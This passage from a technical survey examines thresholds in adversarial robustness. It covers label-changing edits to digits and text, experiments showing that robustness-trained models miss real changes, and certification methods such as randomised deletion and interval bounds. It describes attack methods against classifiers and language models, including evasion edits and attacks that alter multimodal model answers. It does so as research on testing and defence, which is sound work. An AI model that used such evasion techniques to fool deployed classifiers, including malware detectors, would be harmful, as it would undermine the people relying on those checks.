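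Adding a separate check on meaning does not avoid the difficulty. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, keeps a radius but also requires that a change preserve the intended meaning and the true label. Checking the label is at least as hard as classifying the text, because a program that could always tell whether two texts have the same label could classify any text by comparing it with one example from each class.

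However, the result applies only to perfect alignment, and a measure with a few errors may still be useful. If each comparison between two distances is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the digit classifier, which needs nine correct comparisons, still succeeds at least 91 per cent of the time. Researchers can also still use people as judges. People can label sentences and photographs fairly well but slowly, so their answers can help to test a faster, less reliable classifier.

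### One threshold for many inputs

Even if each input had its own suitable threshold, a single value might not suit them all. Suppose that an office approves an application only if the applicant ticks all three boxes on a form, and that all eight combinations of ticks are equally common. The distance between two forms is the number of boxes that differ.

| Boxes ticked | Correct answer | Share of forms | ε*(x) |
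|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | approve | 12.5% | 1 |
| 2 | reject | 37.5% | 1 |
| 1 | reject | 37.5% | 2 |
| 0 | reject | 12.5% | 3 |

A threshold of 1 is too large for the forms with two or three ticks, because changing one box can change the correct answer. It is smaller than necessary for a form with no ticks, where the answer is still "reject" after any two changes.

A fixed threshold can reverse the ranking of two programs. A program counts as robust on a form if it gives the original form's correct answer for every version within the threshold. At a threshold of 1, a program that always follows the office's rule is robust on only half of the forms, because on the others it correctly changes its answer for at least one version. A program that rejects every application is robust on 87.5 per cent. At a threshold of 2, the first program falls to 12.5 per cent and the second stays at 87.5 per cent.

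*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes the extreme case, in which the threshold covers the whole input space. The corrupted-instance test compares the classifier's answer on each changed input with the original input's label, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does best. The true rule still does best under the error-region test, which uses the changed input's own label.

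In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard recognised early that a norm and a threshold have to be chosen together, so that a person would put every image within the threshold of the original in the same class as the original. They measured the L2 distance from each training image to the nearest image of the opposite class, and set the threshold at a tenth of the average. This threshold is far smaller than the distance for a typical image, but it can be too large for an image unusually close to the opposite class. If nine images are 10 away from the opposite class and one is 0.5 away, the average is 9.05 and the threshold is about 0.9, so a change within the threshold could turn the closest image into one of the opposite class.

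Fawzi and colleagues also give an example in which an L∞ threshold that suits one kind of picture fails for another. They consider a limit of about 0.1 safe for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. They then drew a basketball, a football and an umbrella whose pixels vary only between white and pale grey. Any two of these drawings are less than 0.11 apart, so a limit of 0.11 lets an attacker turn the basketball into the football. An L2 limit that encloses the same volume of possible images excludes this change. They conclude that the choice of norm is "strongly application-dependent".

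In text, ε*(x) is smallest for inputs near the border between two labels. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, point out that when a sentence's sentiment is borderline, a small edit may rightly change a classifier's answer. Two character edits turn "The film was fine" into "The film was fun", which changes a lukewarm review into a positive one. A long review that condemns the plot, the acting and the music would need many more edits before readers saw it as favourable. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes letting the threshold vary with the input.

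### The same text in different tasks

The label-changing distance also depends on the classifier's task. Changing one character turns "We are now hiring" into "We are not hiring". If the task is to decide whether the firm is hiring, this edit changes the correct label, so a threshold of 1 is harmful. If the task is to sort notices by subject, the edit is a fair test because both sentences are about employment.

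Replacing "why" with "wherefore", an example from Morris and colleagues, is harmless in most tasks, but it changes the correct answer when the task is to date the English. Even a perfect measure of meaning would therefore be the wrong measure for that task.

A change of meaning can also leave the label unchanged. Chen and colleagues consider a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, and the second says that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" reverses what the first sentence says about the weather, but the second still follows from the proposal to go out.

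Dividing inputs into finer classes can reduce ε*(x) but never increase it. A picture of a dog and a picture of a cat are still in different classes when the classes are breeds, but pictures of two dog breeds may be much closer together than any picture of a dog is to one of a cat. A threshold that is safe for telling dogs from cats may therefore be too large for telling terriers from spaniels, even with the same photographs and norm.

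### When classes are far apart

Alignment is a much stronger condition than a defence needs. For example, if two members of class A are at positions 0 and 10 on a line and one member of class B is at position 4, the measure is misaligned, because the input at 0 is closer to class B than to the other member of class A. But the classes are still at least 4 apart, so a threshold of 1 causes no conflict between them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) distinguishes alignment from this separation between classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier benefits from alignment because it needs new inputs to be close to examples of their own class, while a robustness threshold depends on separation.

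Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if every two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and gives the same label to everything within a distance r of that input.

Their classifier picks the class with the nearest member, counting all possible members and not only those in a training set. Suppose an input x is in class A and a changed version x' is at most r away, so x' is at most r from class A. If x' were less than r from some z in another class, the triangle inequality would put x less than 2r from z, which contradicts the assumption that different classes are at least 2r apart. So no other class is closer to x' than A is. The argument works for any metric, including edit distance, but not for scores such as 1 − cos that violate the triangle inequality.

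The factor of 2 is there because the areas around two inputs can overlap. Suppose that the signal 00 means "stop", 11 means "go", and 01 and 10 mean nothing. A threshold of 1 is below the label-changing distance of both meaningful signals, which is 2. But 01 is one change away from each, so a robust classifier would have to answer both "stop" and "go" for it. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates the same conflict with two nearby points of different classes and one large radius. If every input had a proper label, this conflict could not occur with a threshold below ε*(x) for both signals, because the input between them would have a different label from at least one of them, and that signal's ε*(x) would then be no larger than the threshold.

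Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs).

| Collection | Closest pair of training images | Typical threshold | Distance divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
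| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

In every row, the closest pair is more than twice the threshold apart. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few very noisy images and some duplicates to get these figures, including one SVHN image that appears under more than one label. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these collections, and that the lower accuracy of robust models comes from current training methods.

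That conclusion holds for the collected images, but the distances in the table only measure how far an image is from the nearest collected image of another class. An attacker can make images that nobody collected, so the true label may change at a much smaller distance. The distances in the table are therefore upper limits on ε*(x), while a safe threshold needs a lower limit. Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits by at most 0.3 or 0.4 in the L∞ norm and found that people read some of them as different digits, although the closest two digits of different classes in the collection are 0.737 apart. The theorem guarantees that some classifier keeps the original label within the radius, but not that this label is correct there.

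Still, small thresholds can expose real errors. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) studies attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels and make a model that answers questions about images answer as if the image showed something else. A change that faint rarely alters what a person sees, so a model that gives a different answer is almost certainly wrong.

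News topics are a similar case in text. An article's topic usually depends on many words, so a few misspellings will not turn a football report into business news. The crowd workers in the HotFlip study by Ebrahimi and colleagues still recognised most topics after character edits, so when such an edit changes a classifier's answer, the classifier has most likely made a mistake. Replacing whole words is much more likely to affect meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added restrictions, such as keeping the same part of speech. The topics are not perfectly separated, however, and the workers misclassified some unaltered items that were probably close to the border between two topics.

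### Useful, harmful and empty thresholds

Whether a threshold is usable depends mainly on how many inputs it is too large for. Let p be the share of inputs for which ε*(x) is at most ε. A classifier that always agrees with the oracle changes its answer within the threshold for exactly those inputs, so its robust accuracy is 1 − p. If another classifier has a robust accuracy s greater than 1 − p, then for a share of at least s + p − 1 of the inputs, it gives a wrong answer to some input within the threshold. For the forms with three boxes and a threshold of 1, p is 0.5. The program that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of 0.875, so for at least 37.5 per cent of the forms, it must give a wrong answer to some form within the threshold. These are the forms with two ticks, which it would still reject after the applicant ticked the last box.

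| Threshold | Condition | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | p is close to 0, areas around different classes don't overlap, and the threshold admits changes that fool real models | most failures are genuine errors | a few misspelled letters in a news item |
| Harmful | p is large | the highest scores require wrong answers | one changed box on the form |
| Empty | every threshold that keeps p low excludes the changes worth testing | a good score means little | zero edits to "We are now hiring" |

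The parity rule that Gourdeau and colleagues analysed has no useful threshold, because p is 1 for any threshold of one bit or more, and a smaller threshold allows no changes. Most collections of real inputs are mixed, so a threshold may be useful for most inputs in a collection and harmful for the rest. A large p does less damage if the threshold only limits what an attacker may do and people check the label of each successful change afterwards. It does the most damage if a training program rewards the classifier for keeping the old label everywhere within the threshold.

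Labelling a random sample of small changes is not enough to estimate p. With 26 letters and a space, and ignoring capitals, 928 texts are exactly one edit away from "We are now hiring". Nearly all of them are obvious misspellings, and only a handful, such as "We are not hiring" and "We are now firing", change the label. If there were five of these, a random sample of 100 texts would miss them all more than half of the time. Someone has to search for the smallest change that alters the label, and the size of the smallest one they find is only an upper limit on ε*(x), because a smaller one may exist.

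## Experiments on robust models that miss real changes

Tramèr and colleagues used the MNIST handwritten digits to test whether robust models miss changes that alter the true label. They searched for small edits that changed the label and compared the models' answers with people's. They chose MNIST because no other image dataset had models robust to sizeable changes. The same researchers had described an early version of the experiment in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

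### Turning one digit into another

To alter an 8, for instance, a program searches the training images of all other digits for the closest one. It may first rotate each image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 of its 28 pixels, slant it or resize it, since these changes rarely turn one digit into another. If the closest match is a 3, the L0 version of the attack finds the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and copies different combinations of clusters into the 8. Erasing the strokes that close the 8's loops may be enough to make a 3, and copying the rest of the 3's outline would only make the change larger. A separate model, trained to generate digits, scores how convincing each result looks. Choosing among combinations this way halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differed from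 their originals in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels.

The L∞ version is simpler. It moves every pixel towards the matching pixel of the other digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

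| Limit | Made by | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| L0 | program | 55% |
| L∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, the person succeeded far more often than the program, so a digit that the program failed to change may still be close to one with a different label. A limit of 0.3 was much safer, even against editing by hand.

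The figures for the program may be slightly too high. For the L0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which makes 107 images when there were only 100. The text of the 2019 version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the L∞ attack at 0.3. The higher figures may include images where the most common answer was a new label but fewer than 70 per cent of people chose it.

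### How robust models labelled the altered digits

The table compares two scores for four models. "Robust accuracy" is the share of digits to which a model still gives the correct original label under a standard attack. "Agreement" is the share of relabelled images (those that people gave a new label) to which the model gives the same new label. ABS classifies an image by how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white.

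| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At each limit, the models with the highest robust accuracy agreed least with people. The agreement figures come from only 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, and the undefended model's advantage depends on which undefended model is tested. In the 2019 version, the undefended model agreed with people on 54 per cent of the relabelled L0 images, about the same as some of the robust models, and on none of the L∞ images. The undefended model in the later paper agreed with people on 80 per cent of the L0 images.

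A comparison of models with the same design is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained such models against L∞ changes, with limits from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger limits agreed less often with people on the relabelled images. Training also did harm at sizes where it gave little protection. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6 per cent robust accuracy against changes of 0.3, yet it missed more changes of that size that altered the label people gave than an undefended model did.

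They also tested a certified model, which comes with a proof that its answer cannot change within a given distance of certain inputs. For changes of up to 0.4, the proof guarantees the original, correct label on at least 87 per cent of the test digits. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 per cent (60 per cent in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. A program that repeated each digit's original label would have agreed with people about as often as the model did on both sets.

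The formula s + p − 1 from the previous section can be used to estimate how often the certified model must fail. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, about 88 per cent of digits can change their true label within a distance of 0.4. The model keeps the original label throughout that distance for at least 87 per cent of digits, so for at least 75 per cent it must mislabel some image within that distance. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the model's answer stays constant.

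### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Binary-ABS first turns each pixel fully black or white, which helps explain how a model can ignore real changes and still do well on test images. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so this step loses little information, but it also erases most changes smaller than 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 with added grey strokes that make it a 4 to a human reader. This step removes the strokes and makes the image identical to the original 1.

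Tramèr and colleagues give a more general explanation using an artificial task. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label only slightly more than half the time among all possible inputs. In the collected data it matches much more often, say 95 per cent of the time, because the people who assembled the data left out unusual inputs. A model that uses only the second number is therefore right 95 per cent of the time on this data, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label without changing the model's answer.

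They suggest a similar pattern in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, but adding bright pixels to another digit doesn't make it an 8.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a task where searching for only one kind of error would mislead. A model has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Each point has 500 coordinates, and the model ignores ten of them but still gets nearly every test point right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the model will keep answering "inner". A search for harmless changes that flip the answer succeeds only on the outer sphere, so it finds nothing wrong with inner points.

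To vary the training images, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding the worst L∞ change they could find. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large L∞ limits still did worse than an undefended model.

Nobody could run the same experiment on photographs at the time, because no model withstood changes large enough to alter what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some defences were getting close to this. A few were designed to resist L∞ changes of 32/255 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and other researchers had found that changes of that size could turn an image of one class into an image of another.

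### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They call sensitivity adversarial examples "fickle" and invariance adversarial examples "obstinate". Their main tasks were MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and QQP, where a model decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

The main experiment trained models with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words in the training sentences with synonyms and keeps the original labels. The synonyms are words whose GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The experiment then tested the trained models with two attacks. The synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeds if the answer stays the same.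 The experiment used the antonym attack only where an antonym was likely to change the correct label, so it left out MNLI pairs labelled "neither" and QQP pairs that were not duplicates.

The table gives the attack success rates against BERT. A2T training uses examples from the A2T attack, and the two BAT rows show results for the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
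|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT, pairwise | 26.7% | 35.5% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| BAT, triplet | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much less fickle but somewhat more obstinate on both tasks. Accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs stayed at about 84 per cent with every method, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. A2T training also reduced the success of synonym attacks, but it avoided this trade-off on BERT, which became slightly less obstinate on MNLI and clearly less so on QQP. RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, became slightly more obstinate on both tasks with A2T.

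The type of label-changing edit matters too. In another test, Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation, for example changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER training made models miss more of these edits on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI.

In calculating these success rates, Chen and colleagues assumed that the antonym changes the true label. They did not check this for each example, and they acknowledge that the label sometimes stays the same. The attack searches for a swap that leaves the model's answer unchanged, and swaps that don't change the label are especially likely to do that. The antonym figures therefore probably overstate how many real changes the models miss. Part of the increase under SAFER may even be an improvement, because a steadier model will correctly keep its answer after more of the swaps that don't change the label. Having people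 label a sample of the altered texts would have helped to settle this. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of label-changing edits written by language models, had people label 45 edited texts from each of three data sets.

### Training on both kinds of change

Balanced Adversarial Training, or BAT, uses synonyms and antonyms together. For each training text x, a program makes one version x_s with synonyms and another version x_a with antonyms. Training then moves the model's internal vector for x closer to that of x_s and further from that of x_a. This technique is called contrastive learning. The triplet version adds the following penalty to the usual training error:

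max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

The distance d between vectors is based on cosine similarity and runs from 0 to 1. The margin m is how much further from the original the antonym version should be than the synonym version. If m is 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version is at distance 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3, or 0.8. With this margin, the penalty falls to zero only if the synonym version is at distance 0 and the antonym version is at distance 1. The pairwise loss penalises the two distances separately.

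The triplet version reduced the antonym attack's success rate on MNLI from 57.5 to 34.3 per cent without reducing ordinary accuracy, but it protected against synonym attacks less well than SAFER did. The synonym attack succeeded in 25.7 per cent of cases, compared with 36.6 per cent for ordinary training and 10.6 per cent for SAFER.

BAT trains on antonyms from the same WordNet lists that the attack uses, so these results don't show that it would detect other changes that alter the label, such as a different number or date. Like the attack, BAT also assumes without checking that swapping in an antonym changes the true label. When it doesn't, BAT trains the model to separate two texts that should get the same answer, and doing so raises the model's score on the antonym test.

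### How small a label-changing edit can be

People can write label-changing edits directly, which avoids having to guess whether an antonym will change the label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew ten language data sets well to make small changes to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues call the edited versions of an example its contrast set. Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs within some distance of the original, but the editors chose that distance by judgement instead of using a formula.

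Some edits replace a single word. In one example, the task is to decide which event came first in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. Most edits took one to three minutes to write.

The editors worked without consulting a model, so they were not looking for edits that models would miss. Models still did worse on the edited examples in all ten data sets. For four of the data sets, the researchers also tested themselves on examples their colleagues had edited. The scores are out of 100.

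| Task | Model, original → edited | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| Perspectrum: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES: how does a passage apply to a new situation? | 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

People's scores fell less than the models' on every task, so the edited examples were not simply much harder or badly written. None of these models had been trained specifically to resist attacks, yet they still missed real changes. The fault is therefore common, and robustness training can make it worse, as it did for the digit models.

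In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the edits to the 488 film reviews in Gardner and colleagues' set. They also asked language models to make small changes to film reviews without changing the sentiment, and tested the classifier DistilBERT on the edited reviews. Edit distance in the table is Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text, though the paper sometimes describes the unit as characters and sometimes as tokens. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

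| Editor | Intended effect on the label | Edit distance | Similarity | DistilBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | change it | 0.136 | 0.939 | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | keep it | 0.133 | 0.953 | 95.4% |
| GPT-4 | keep it | 0.157 | 0.942 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | keep it | 0.162 | 0.931 | 88.8% |

By both measures, edits that reversed a review's verdict were on average about the same size as edits meant to preserve it. A threshold loose enough to accept a typical harmless edit would also accept a typical reversal. The comparison is approximate because experts wrote the reversals and language models wrote the other edits, using different samples of reviews, and nobody checked whether the language models had preserved the sentiment. The experts' edits had an average similarity of 0.939, slightly above the minimum of 0.936 that the BAE attack requires. However, BAE compares only a few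 words around each change, which usually gives lower scores than comparing whole reviews.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, measured how many words people changed when editing IMDb reviews. In 76 reviews where the edit also changed their model's prediction, the edit distance averaged 14.9 per cent of the review's length. In the run described in the first section, DeepWordBug changed a similar share of the words in film reviews, 15.5 per cent, using misspellings presumed harmless.

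These sizes are upper limits on the label-changing distance, since another editor might have changed the label by editing fewer words. In one review, an editor changed only "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy". There are also many ways to reverse the same review. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two crowd workers and asked them to reverse the sentiment without making unnecessary changes. Of the words in the original reviews that either worker edited, both edited only about a quarter. The overlap was 42 per cent for reviews of up to 50 words and 16 per cent for the longest ones.

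Simple classifiers got about half of the edited reviews wrong, which is no better than guessing. One linear model, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, was right on 80.0 per cent of other original reviews but only 51.0 per cent of edited ones. BERT, trained on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4 to 82.2 per cent. Even after training on 500,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, BERT's accuracy on that task fell further, from 90.4 to 54.3 per cent, when workers had edited the first sentence to change the correct answer.

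Adding the edited reviews to the training data helped. Unlike BAT, this approach relied on edits that people wrote to fit the new label. The table compares BERT models trained on the same number of film reviews, about 3,400.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Half originals, half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The mixed training lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised it on edited ones by 9 points. Some of the gain may come from learning the crowd workers' habits, because a separate BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3 per cent of the time. But the mixed training also raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from other sources, where those habits would not have helped, from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon product reviews and from 85.3 to 89.4 per cent on Yelp.

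BERT and its relatives are far weaker than current language models, which notice many small edits that change the correct label. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, discussed above, gpt-oss-120b recognised such edits in reviews about as well as a single reader. This result doesn't show whether training such a model to ignore small edits would make it miss real changes, as SAFER training seems to have done with BERT.

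## Guarantees within an edit distance

The success rates in the previous section come from running attacks, and a stronger attack might have found changes that those missed. A certificate rules this out within a stated distance. It is a proof that a classifier f gives the same answer to an input x and to everything near it:

f(x') = f(x) whenever d(x, x') ≤ r.

The number r is the certified radius. If r is three word edits, no attack that makes three or fewer edits can change the model's answer, including attacks not yet invented.

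The formula doesn't include the labelling oracle, so a certificate can be valid even if the answer is wrong. Researchers partly correct for this by reporting certified (or verified) accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. They can't do the same for the neighbours of x, because nobody has collected their true labels. The certified digit model in the previous section had a valid proof and still disagreed with people about many altered digits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) give a text example in *RS-Del*. "He likes cat" is one word away from "He hates cat", so a classifier with a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence must give both the same answer. If the task is to judge his attitude, that answer is wrong for one of them.

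### Boxes around synonyms

Interval bound propagation, which researchers first applied to text in 2019, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside a network could take. Suppose an attacker may swap "film", "movie" and "picture" for one another, and each word's embedding has only two entries, a and b. One unit in the next layer computes 2a − b.

| | a | b | 2a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
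| film | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| movie | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| picture | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Box around all three | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

The lowest value for the box combines the smallest a with the largest b. No word has that combination, so the bound of −0.5 is lower than necessary. The program passes the interval through each remaining layer. If the winning class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case, no exchange of synonyms can change the answer. A single pass covers all combinations, which for ten words with four synonyms each means nearly ten million texts.

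The bounds get looser with each layer. In *NLP Verification*, a study of proofs about language classifiers, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) note that the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything useful in networks with more than about ten layers.

The method also needs a short list of replacements for each position in the text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that it can't handle edit distance because insertions and deletions change the length of the text, while the boxes assume a fixed number of positions. Substitutions are also a problem without such a list, because even an attacker who may replace only one word can choose any position and any replacement. The box at every position then has to enclose the whole vocabulary. Together, the boxes contain every text of that length, and the proof succeeds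 only if the classifier gives all of them the same answer.

One way around this is to run the first layers separately on every altered text and enclose the results in a box. This was practical for typing errors on neighbouring keys, which gave at most 722 versions of an item from AG's News. Allowing any single character edit raises the maximum to 85,686. For these edits, the method took slightly longer than checking the classifier's output for every version, which gives an exact result.

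### Voting on shortened copies

RS-Del, short for randomised deletion, makes many copies of a text, deletes each token from each copy with probability p, and has an ordinary classifier label what remains of each copy. It returns the class with the most votes. Let μ be that class's share of the vote.

To see how an attack affects μ, suppose that the attacker substitutes r tokens. In a share p^r of the copies, all r of those positions are deleted, and the copies of the old and new texts are then identical. The other copies make up a share 1 − p^r. In the worst case, all of them voted for the winning class before the attack and none do afterwards. The winning class's new share is therefore at least

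μ − (1 − p^r) = μ − 1 + p^r.

Insertions and deletions do less damage than substitutions. If the attacker adds r tokens, a share p^r of the new copies have lost all of them and look just like copies of the old text, so the new share is at least μp^r. If the attacker removes r tokens, the new share is at least (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r. When the bound for substitutions is positive, neither of these bounds is below it, so it holds for any mixture of r substitutions, insertions and deletions, even though the method itself only deletes tokens.

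Take two classes, μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9. The answer is safe while the bound stays above 0.5.

| Edits | p^r | Lower bound on the winning share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

The certified radius is 5. It would be 6 if the attacker could only add tokens and 21 if the attacker could only remove them.

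*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to more than two classes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which proposes substitutes for such certificates that need less computation, also states the matching upper bound, that no class can gain more than 1 − p^r of the vote. The winner may lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so the guarantee requires the winner to lead by more than 2(1 − p^r). With p = 0.8, a radius of 2 requires a lead of 72 percentage points and a radius of 3 requires almost 98.

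Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a long text, because the number of possible copies doubles with each token. CERT-ED uses 1,000 random copies to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate the vote, and its certificates hold with 95 per cent confidence. The underlying classifier also needs training on shortened texts.

The same bound makes the method unsuitable for texts where changing one word changes the correct answer. With p = 0.9, the share of "yes" votes can differ by at most 0.1 between "We are now hiring" and "We are not hiring". The method gets both right only if the share is above one half for the first notice and below it for the second, so both shares must be within 0.1 of one half, which is too close for a certificate.

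### Results for malware and text

Huang and colleagues first applied RS-Del to malware detection, treating each byte of a program as a token. The table gives results for one collection of Windows programs. The last column follows from the formula, because p^r has to stay above 0.5 even if every copy votes for the same class.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
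|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median is at or near the maximum in every row, so the deletion rate determines the radius for most programs. At a suitable setting, the detector classified 91 per cent of the programs correctly with a radius of at least 128 bytes. That is a tiny part of a typical file, but Huang and colleagues found that 83 per cent of matches in a rule set that security companies use to recognise malware depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

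Keeping the same answer after every small edit is mostly desirable when the program is malicious. The detector will also flag some versions that the edits have broken, but this does little harm. A certificate for a harmless program is more doubtful, because it also covers versions with up to 128 bytes of harmful code inserted. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes, without losing accuracy, by moving the cut-off for the vote.

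For text, CERT-ED treats each word as a token. For each data set, the table gives the results at the deletion rate that the paper highlights.

| Data set | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, without → with deletion | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 words |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 words |
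| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 words |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 words |

The film reviews and the spam emails have about the same length and deletion rate, but the spam filter has three times the radius. After deletion, an average text in either collection has about 23 words left. That seems to be enough to recognise spam, while the votes on film reviews are more divided. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective. The method therefore gives its largest radii where the evidence is spread over many words, which is also where a few edits are least likely to change the true label.

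Deletion also helped against real attacks, which weren't limited to the certified radius. With a deletion rate of 90 per cent, accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler was 56.1 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

A fixed deletion rate is wasteful for long texts, which can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that about the same number of words remains in every text above a certain length. Keeping 23 words, for example, means deleting 90 per cent of a 230-word text and 95 per cent of a 460-word text. Together with a version that tunes the rate for each range of lengths, this method increased the mean radius by more than 50 per cent on average and reduced accuracy by at most 2 per cent. The radius still measures edit distance, which Huang and colleagues call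 a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### Dividing the margin by the cost of an edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives certificates that hold with certainty and cover all character edits. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the margin is the winning score minus another class's score. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG. The certified radius is therefore at least

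margin / G, rounded down,

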